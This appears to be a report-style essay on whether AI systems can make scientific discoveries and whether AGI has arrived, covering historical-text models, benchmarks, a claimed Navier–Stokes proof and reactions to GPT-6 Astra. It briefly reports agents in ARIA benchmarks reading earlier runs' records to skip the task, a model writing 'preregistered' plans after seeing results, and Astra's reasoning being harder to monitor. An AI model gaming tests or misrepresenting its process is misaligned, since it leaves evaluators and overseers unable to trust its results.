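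Another problem is that the test uses a single famous success as its standard, so a system could match a leading physicist of the time and still fail. Thousands of physicists had access to the same literature as Einstein, who took eight years to get from the equivalence principle to the finished theory and had help from the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström developed a rival theory that was compatible with special relativity but gave the wrong result for Mercury's orbit. A system that invented Nordström's theory would fail the test. A set of 50 discoveries of varying difficulty would be more informative because it would show how much a system can do.

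### Models trained on old text

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to forget everything after a certain date does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally related to the question. Researchers have therefore begun to train models from scratch on historical text, even though it would be easier to run the test by telling a modern model to forget everything after 1911.

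*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes one of the largest of these models. Talkie has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Its results show how hard it is to keep later facts out of the training data. Although Levine and colleagues call models of this kind "contamination-free by construction", Talkie learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can get in through a misdated document or a modern editor's footnote. A single footnote about curved space could spoil the result of an Einstein test.

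*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 to measure leaks of later text into TypewriterLM and similar language models. If a model can answer a question about an event after its cut-off, later text has probably leaked into its training data. The results are biased towards events that modern models know, because a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, helped to select the events and scored the answers. The method is well suited to detecting leaked knowledge of wars and presidents, but a stray idea from later physics would be harder to detect.

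The shortage of text may be a more serious obstacle. Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That model would be much weaker than those of 2026, so if it failed to find general relativity, this would reveal little about current methods. Much of the text is also in poor condition. A model learned only 30 per cent as efficiently from text transcribed by conventional scanning software as from text transcribed by people, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer software made fewer errors but sometimes inserted modern facts. Talkie also learned mainly from English, whereas Einstein drew heavily on physics and mathematics published in German, French and Italian.

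Even teaching a model trained on old text to converse can introduce modern ideas. Levine and colleagues began Talkie's conversational training with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides, but then used Claude to judge its answers and chat with it. After this training, an earlier version of Talkie answered in listicles.

The results so far are modest. When Levine and colleagues showed their historical models a few programs in Python, a language created around 1990, the models could write some new ones. All the correct answers were single lines or small changes to an example. In the best case, Talkie received a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. These tasks required the models to go only slightly beyond their training text.

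### Invented worlds and hidden ideas

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) cites a project called Machina Mirabilis as a recent attempt at the historical test. As an alternative, it suggests putting AI systems in artificial worlds with hidden laws, which old books can't reveal because the testers have only just invented them. The paper argues that if AI systems found simple theories there but produced nothing comparable about the real world, the remaining laws of physics might be too complex or too hard to test. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) divides the route from observation to theory into steps and tests each separately. This makes it easier to see where a system fails, though a system could pass every step and still be unable to put them together.

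Tests set in invented worlds can leak answers in other ways. ARIA (2026), a British government agency that funds research, runs benchmarks in which agents have to discover the rules of a simulated world. In early runs, some agents tried to read the records of previous attempts instead of working out the rules.

Other researchers test whether models can arrive at the ideas in real papers. *Reconstruction* (2026) gives a model the works that a paper cites, with nothing published after the paper, and asks for the paper's central idea. Judges decide whether the model's answer matches the paper's idea without knowing the source of either. This sensibly limits leaks, but the list of cited works is a strong hint. Swanson's greatest difficulty was that nobody had put the fish-oil papers and the Raynaud's papers on the same list. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, removes the specialist vocabulary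 from well-known discoveries and presents them as puzzles. This makes the answer harder to recite, but the puzzle's writer has already identified the problem worth solving.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) leaves more of the choice to the model. Its agents search literature published up to 2025 and propose research ideas, which testers compare with papers published in 2026. The match was far below the human level. On ideas, it was 26 per cent for two models from 2025 and 14 per cent for models released in 2026. On citations, the newer models did better, with 28 per cent compared with 22. They may therefore be better at finding the literature that researchers use, but not at predicting what researchers do with it. However, the human authors may have read work from 2026 that the agents could not see. The benchmark would also count an excellent idea as a miss if nobody published it that year.

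Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested in 2025 that researchers avoid old text by testing models on a recent discovery that the models could not yet know about. Researchers would check whether a model starts to ask the right questions. They could use the best current models, but each discovery would stop being useful for the test once newer models had trained on it.

### The argument that architecture rules out breakthroughs

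*Mean Articulation Machines*, the article from the journal *Strategy Science* that discusses competing on the same advice, argues that language models cannot make scientific or strategic breakthroughs because of how they work. The argument has four premises:

1. A language model learns patterns in text and favours the common ones.
2. It gives rare combinations of words a very low probability, and the usual methods of choosing the next word discard most of them.
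3. A breakthrough contradicts several widely held beliefs at once, so the training text contains little or nothing in its favour.
4. Telling the model to reject accepted beliefs doesn't help, because nobody knows in advance which ones to reject.

The main scientific example is special relativity, which abandoned absolute time and the ether, the substance that was supposed to carry light. The business example is the first iPhone. Apple gave up the physical keyboard, removable battery, plastic screen and fast 3G data, and put a version of its desktop operating system on a phone. The article predicts that a language model asked in 2006 to design an innovative phone would have produced something like a slightly better BlackBerry.

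*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) makes a related argument in mathematical form. It starts from the set of all inputs and outputs in the training data and derives limits on what a model can do beyond that set. Models routinely write new paragraphs, almost all of which fall outside a set of exact past examples, so the argument depends on how close a new result must be to those examples to count as inside the set.

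### Mathematics and an enzyme in 2026

One of the clearest results from 2026 bearing on these premises comes from Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set. It contains 68 problems from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed hundreds of questions that others could not answer. AI solved two (3 per cent) within the set's budget and five (7 per cent) across all attempts.

The Navier–Stokes result is much larger. The question is whether smooth fluid flow can break down in finite time, and it is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked on the problem, exchanging 2.7 million messages and producing about 130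 billion tokens. Another model then spent 17 hours putting the proof into Lean, a language in which software can check every step.

Lean can confirm that the steps follow, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the problem Clay posed. Two weeks after the announcement, mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Clay had not accepted it, and its rules require publication and then a wait of at least two years. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

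How independently the system worked is also in dispute. International Business Times reports that OpenAI started work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. Their result turned out to concern different equations. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that rumours also circulated about the origins of OpenAI's proof, and that the company denied all the allegations. Even if the proof used no one else's work, news that a related problem has been solved is a useful hint about where to search.

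In October OpenAI released another 722 manuscripts by the same model. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the rest could contain errors. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), published in November, reports that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification when they came out and that mathematicians were still examining the Navier–Stokes proof at the time. The 722 manuscripts should therefore be counted as claims rather than discoveries.

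The enzyme claim is harder to assess. Anthropic announced in September that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen then told *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If those findings included the crucial link, Claude's contribution may have been closer to analysis than to discovery. Only a complete record of what the researchers told Claude, and when, could settle this.

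### How the four premises hold up

The first premise fairly describes a model that has only learned to predict text. Developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers and reward whatever works, whether or not it is common. *Mean Articulation Machines* discusses later training mainly as a way to make answers more natural and truthful. Much of its evidence comes from older models. For example, it reports that language models scored below 10 per cent in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, but GPT-6 Astra has since finished nearly all the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3.

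Contrary to the second premise, an unlikely idea does not have to begin with an unlikely word. Suppose an argument has 200 steps and the model gives each one a probability of 90 per cent. The whole argument then has a probability of less than one in a billion (0.9 to the power of 200), yet no step is unusual enough for the model to discard. The Navier–Stokes proof, if it stands, is strong evidence that a model can reach a result that was not in its training text. Even if the proof only recombines known techniques, recombination is much less of a limitation than the article suggests if it can settle a question that had been open for about 90 years.

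The third premise holds up better. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, told NPR that everyone expected Navier–Stokes to be the next of the prize problems to fall, and researchers were already looking for cases in which the equations break down. Unlike special relativity, the proof did not require anyone to give up a set of established beliefs. None of the results above is a clear example of an AI system giving up such beliefs. However, the article says that no benchmark measures this ability, so its claim that current models will "never" make such breakthroughs rests on an argument about their design and has not been tested directly.

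One objection to the fourth premise is that a system does not have to know which beliefs to reject if it can try rejecting every combination. Ten established beliefs give 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three, which is few enough for a team of agents to explore. Recognising a useful combination is harder. In physics, known observations such as the orbit of Mercury can help, but in 2006 the only real way to test the idea of a phone without a keyboard was to build one and see whether people bought it. The argument is therefore more convincing for business strategy than for science. Even so, the iPhone is an example chosen with hindsight, since many companies have defied their industry and failed. It was also less unusual than the article implies, because LG had announced a touchscreen phone without a keypad in December 2006.

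### Search and insight

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours amount to about 100 years of continuous work. This looks more like search, which means trying many routes and keeping one that succeeds, than like insight, which means seeing why a route should work before following it. The two overlap, since a searcher with no insight would waste most of its attempts. But enough attempts can make up for a lot. If one attempt has a chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

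1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a chance of one in a thousand, 100 attempts succeed about 10 per cent of the time and 10,000 attempts almost always do.

The number of attempts matters a great deal when comparing abilities, though not when the only question is whether a theorem is true. On one of its benchmarks, ARIA runs each model three times in each world and reports the best run. A model that succeeded on 40 per cent of runs would be credited with success in 78 per cent of worlds. On another benchmark, ARIA makes 50 attempts and looks at how much they vary, which reveals more about reliability. Epoch's two figures for the Erdős problems are similarly useful because they separate what AI did within a fixed budget from what it did with more chances.

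Human science also involves a lot of search. Many physicists worked on gravity, and we remember the one who succeeded. So a fair comparison for 10,000 agents may be a whole profession over several years, while one run of one model is closer to a single physicist.

Insight can also mean an explanation that other people can use. Swanson's idea can be stated in one sentence, so doctors could understand it and design a trial. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Swanson's idea and the proof would both get full marks on a test that scores only the final answer.

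Search also depends on a quick way to recognise success. Lean can reject thousands of faulty proofs in the time it takes to run one medical trial. The ferry company can have an AI system generate 10,000 plans for a new ship, but it has no similarly quick way to tell which plans would succeed, and it can order only one ship.

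## GPT-6 Astra and the claim that AGI has arrived

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, Sam Altman told reporters that using it felt like talking to a PhD-level expert in any topic. He compared GPT-3 to a high-school student and GPT-4 to a college student. He did not call GPT-5 AGI, and said it still lacked something important because it did not keep learning after its release.

OpenAI supported the comparison mainly with test scores. GPT-5 scored 94.6 per cent on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, and a version that reasoned for longer scored 88.4 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. OpenAI also said GPT-5 matched or beat experts about half the time in an internal test of work from more than 40 occupations. In GDPval, which OpenAI published the next month, the figure was 39 per cent.

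Users soon posted mistakes that no expert would make, such as miscounting the letter b in "blueberry". Altman blamed part of the poor first impression on a fault in the software that chose between GPT-5's faster and slower modes. Other customers missed GPT-4o's manner, and OpenAI restored that model for subscribers. Marcus called GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming. The blueberry mistake is weak evidence about a model's knowledge of chemistry, since models process text in chunks instead of letters. But it is a fair objection to calling GPT-5 an expert, because people who consult an expert do not expect to check the trivial parts of the answer.

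### Three statements in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, on 3 September 2026. Its launch text, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes Astra as the world's most intelligent and aligned model and reports about 40 benchmark results. The body of the text uses "AGI" only in the names of benchmarks.

Greg Brockman went further at a press briefing that day, which he ended by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reports that Brockman said AGI no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contracts and had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He added, "For me personally, I do think we're there", but did not declare Astra to be AGI on the company's behalf.

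Brockman's main reason seems to have been computer use. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that Brockman thought this ability could mark the start of the AGI era. He explained why it matters in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. Until recently, developers had to write a connector for each program they wanted a model to use, and many programs had no way to accept one. A model that can work with a screen, mouse and keyboard can in principle use any program that people use. This is a good argument that Astra is more general than earlier models, but not that it is reliable. Astra scored 72.6 per cent, with partial credit, on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks.

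Brockman came close to a definition in the same interview. He called people's definitions "blurry" and said OpenAI had once expected a moment when everyone would recognise that AGI had arrived. He focuses on whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. He regards it as a detail whether the system does this by changing its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or by writing notes to itself. If notes are enough, the ability that Altman found missing in GPT-5 is much easier to supply, though Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the notes a contortion.

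Jensen Huang wrote "AGI has arrived" on X on Sunday 6 September. He credited 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, after deleting a post that said 300,000 (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). In March, he had been answering a question with a definite standard, a billion-dollar company, which the podcaster Lex Fridman had proposed (Fortune, 2026). Huang did not mention that standard in September, and Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that such a company was still hypothetical.

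| Statement | Claim | Definition or evidence given |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, August 2025 | GPT-5 is like a PhD-level expert, but is not AGI | No definition; test scores |
| Huang, March 2026 | AGI exists | Building a $1 billion company, even if it does not last |
| OpenAI's launch text, 3 September 2026 | Astra is the world's most intelligent model | About 40 benchmark results; no claim of AGI |
| Brockman, 3 September 2026 | He personally thinks AGI is here | No definition at the briefing; pointed to computer use |
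| Huang, 6 September 2026 | AGI has arrived with Astra | None |

Business Today reports that Brockman then shared Huang's post and wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". No test of Astra could refute that claim, because even if Astra failed, the next model could still qualify as AGI.

### Replies from critics and testers

Marcus accused Huang of attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He told Business Today that declaring victory without a definition causes confusion, and that Astra met only one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with Brundage. The consultancy Forrester thinks AGI does exist, and its report *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of those criteria look more like superintelligence. It also notes that Marcus had helped write another definition,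 with Hendrycks and colleagues. Forrester's criticism of the list is reasonable, but it does not support Huang's claim, because he offered neither definition.

The AGI Society tried to supply the missing standard by assessing Astra against tests researchers had proposed over the decades. It found evidence that Astra had several proposed components of general intelligence, but nobody had tested the model directly for others. The Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and for the Lovelace test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain by how they built it.

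The society also warned against crediting Astra with the Navier–Stokes proof, which a different OpenAI model produced. Brockman and Huang were talking only about Astra.

Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, praised Astra in OpenAI's launch text for "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that he also wrote, in ARC Prize's own post, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

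Other critics questioned the scores. Live Science reports that Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result rose from 98.6 per cent in a draft for journalists to 99.9 per cent on the published page. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed changes like this to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning a test under slightly different conditions to get the best score. The explanation here is fairly innocent, since both figures match ARC Prize's own results at different reasoning settings and OpenAI states that it reports the best result at any setting. This practice makes a model look better, but in this case it added only 1.3 points.

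Astra scores only slightly higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, although Brockman called Astra a "generational leap". OpenAI's own table lists Astra at 61.2, Sol at 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its broad ability would have trouble explaining why the other two models don't qualify.

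Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, as saying he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Results from Humanity's First Exam have since partly supported his prediction, because even a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, did not answer all of the exam's very easy questions correctly every time.

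Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that a high score cannot show that a system has entered a different category of intelligence. She does not believe Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That reason supports saying that the question has no answer yet, so it counts as much against a confident "no" as against a confident "yes".

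### The case that human-level AI already exists

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* seven months before Astra, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent. They argue that this becomes clear when people make fair comparisons and don't judge machines by how closely they resemble humans.

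An extract in Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* gives some of the evidence for human-level AI. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, and readers preferred literary texts by language models to those by expert writers. Models have also achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped mathematicians prove theorems and produced scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed. The range of these results is more persuasive than any single one. The Turing test result is the weakest, because it depended so heavily on the persona prompt.

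The demand for a fair comparison is also hard to dismiss. A surgeon may play chess badly and speak no French, and nobody concludes that she lacks general intelligence. No human would pass a test that required matching the best person at everything. A critic can reply that the surgeon could learn French, whereas a model that can't do something may remain unable to do it until its developer trains a new one. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether using notes and retrieved documents counts as learning.

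Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus answered the *Nature* article in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant robust ability in a wide range of unfamiliar situations, and that success on benchmarks is a weaker achievement. They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The birds could also sort new photographs, but this did not mean they could reason flexibly about people.

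Their best example compares how people and language models judge the reliability of news sources. The two often gave the same verdicts, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models answered confidently. A test that scored only the verdicts would not detect this difference, which would matter a great deal to an editor deciding whether to print a story.

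This is still a difference in behaviour that a better test could measure. The same is true of the pigeons, since a psychologist could give them a new kind of task. So the examples are good reasons to test more widely, but they do not prove that behaviour can never settle the question. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that models struggle with novelty and long tasks. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and METR's software tasks have weakened that claim, at least for problems with clear goals.

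Blaise Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first large language models, and made the case in a 2023 essay with Peter Norvig of Stanford. He told Musser that predicting the next word is special because doing it well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world, and that once a model has mastered language, people can ask it to do almost anything. By his definition, earlier models were already AGI and Astra is a better one. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, but faster, and that it still lacks a creative spark.

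### "Jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick took a position between these in November, after using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch. He defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He notes in One Useful Thing that this definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. He concluded that Fable was "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI".

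He based this on a varied set of projects. In one, he asked Fable to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console, a task for which he knew of no public instructions. Fable read the code of the two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the lights, knob and joystick, and wrote six playable games on the first attempt.

Another project was to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable produced a website covering all 35 major works on the reading list, and Mollick found no major errors. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game in which the visitor rang bells. Fable also explained the rhythm of poems without drawing on what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but didn't identify any of them on its own.

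Mollick says the gaps are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. He isn't always sure whether to blame the AI's taste or his own vague instructions. His definition requires expert performance on "most" tasks, so Fable could fail completely at a few and still meet it, but he finds weaknesses within many tasks that it otherwise does well. A person with good judgement can make up for these weaknesses, so Fable may be very useful to Mollick and much less useful to someone who can't tell a dull website from a good one.

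### From expert-level answers to an expert

Astra scores 96 per cent on GPQA Diamond, which was part of the evidence for calling GPT-5 a PhD-level expert. David Rein and colleagues published the full test, GPQA, in 2023. They hired people who had or were studying for PhDs in biology, physics or chemistry to write 448 four-option multiple-choice questions. Other experts in the same fields answered 65 per cent correctly. Skilled people from different fields answered 34 per cent correctly, although they could search the web and typically spent over half an hour on a question.

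The Diamond set consists of 198 questions that the experts generally got right and most of the non-experts got wrong. Those experts' scores would be a biased baseline because their answers helped select the questions, so OpenAI recruited other people with PhDs in 2024. They averaged about 70 per cent.

Astra's lead over them is real. Someone who knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest can expect to score

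k + (1 − k) / 4.

A score of 70 per cent corresponds to knowing 60 per cent of the answers, and 96 per cent to knowing about 95 per cent. Astra also covers all three sciences, which hardly any scientist could do. (The test can no longer rank the leading models, however, since Google's smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.3 per cent, a difference of one or two questions.)

The experts had to choose one of four answers to questions that someone else had written and already solved. A working biochemist also has to decide which question is worth two years of work, notice that a faulty freezer has ruined the samples, train a student, and judge when the evidence is good enough to publish. Universities award PhDs for original research, which tests some of these abilities. In 2024, OpenAI said that a model that beat the experts on GPQA was not more capable than a PhD in every respect.

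Mollick gave Fable 5.2 a task closer to a doctoral student's work. He told it to find an open question in entrepreneurship research, register its hypothesis and methods in advance, find the data and write a paper. Fable chose to study how registration fees affect the number of new companies. It estimated that registrations rose by about 17 per cent when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17 per cent when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity did not change by comparable amounts, which suggests that many of the extra companies did very little.

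On a first reading, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. But it was 182 pages long, because Fable added an analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. Fable also kept its plans inside the project instead of registering them, and wrote some after seeing earlier results. Researchers register plans to stop themselves from fitting the hypothesis to the data, so this defeated the purpose. Nobody, including Mollick, has fully checked the paper. An examiner would find much of a PhD student's skill in it, but could not yet rely on the result.

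### What the statements changed

The claim's clearest effect was on news coverage. Headlines in Axios, Information Age and Live Science attributed the "AGI era" claim to OpenAI, although Brockman had given it as a personal opinion and OpenAI's launch text did not repeat it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) more precisely attributed it to Brockman. Information Age notes that Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast.

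Demis Hassabis's AGI estimates were already getting shorter before Astra, so his latest one is weak evidence that the September claims influenced other executives. He said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, and in May 2026 that it might arrive around 2030. He has since brought this forward to 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide attributes part of his confidence to progress with AI agents and does not mention the September claims. Hassabis has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AGI more seriously, so his public dates are partly attempts to influence the debate.

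It is harder to show that Brockman's remarks affected policy. Forlini reports that OpenAI gave Astra to the US government for review before the launch, under a voluntary agreement, so the remarks cannot have prompted the review. Officials also had a more specific reason for concern than the disputed AGI label, because OpenAI had found that Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems.

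Share prices are ambiguous evidence. On the first day of trading after Huang's post, the data-centre company CoreWeave rose 15 per cent and the investment group SoftBank 2 per cent, while Nvidia fell 2 per cent. Luria told Roytburg that the companies most dependent on OpenAI had gained because Astra put OpenAI back in the lead. If he is right, investors were responding to the model rather than to the word "AGI".

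Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, are a better guide to what investors expect. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. A standard formula is

r = ρ + θg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth rate and θ is how strongly they prefer steady consumption. Halperin's rule of thumb is that an extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to the rate, which amounts to setting θ at 1. If investors came to expect growth of 10 per cent a year instead of 2, real rates should rise by about eight points. Astra hardly moved them.

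Earlier releases did seem to move bond markets, but in the other direction. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 major releases between November 2022 and December 2025 and found that long-term yields fell around them and stayed lower for weeks. Halperin told Roytburg that this would suggest disappointment. But the falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about AI progress, judging by a crowdsourced forecast, which fits poorly with that explanation. Andrews and Farboodi think investors may be taking transformative AI seriously. Good news could lower yields if, for example, people saved more because they feared losing their jobs.

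Björkegren (2025) found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that yields moved in one direction after releases of closed models and in the opposite direction after releases of open models, which anyone can download and modify. The total effect of AI releases on yields may therefore be smaller than a study of mostly closed models implies.

### Commercial interest and early access

Brockman and Huang both gain if customers believe that AGI has arrived. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for Astra, and Nvidia, which sold the chips used to train it, had $96 billion in revenue in one quarter. TechSpot wrote that Huang sounded as if he was just trying to sell more chips. Reducing OpenAI's payments to Microsoft is not a motive for Brockman, because those payments no longer depend on AGI.

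A financial interest does not make a claim false, and people inside a laboratory see things that outsiders can't. Brockman's opinion deserves more weight than Huang's because OpenAI's staff had used Astra in their own work before it went on sale, and Huang's post showed no sign of similar experience.

Early access can also mislead insiders. Brockman told Stratechery that he did not expect people to love the model behind the first ChatGPT. OpenAI already had GPT-4 by then, and its staff saw only the older model's flaws. Before the release, they had to pay about 200 people to try ChatGPT. Insiders who compare each model with the previous one may be equally poor judges of how it compares with a human professional.

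OpenAI's statements about Astra are more credible when they go against the company's interest. In the launch text, OpenAI admitted that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and called the decline serious. It also published results from internal tasks, which nobody outside the company could have produced. Astra scored 63.9 per cent on database migration, 50 per cent on design and 40.9 per cent on data science.
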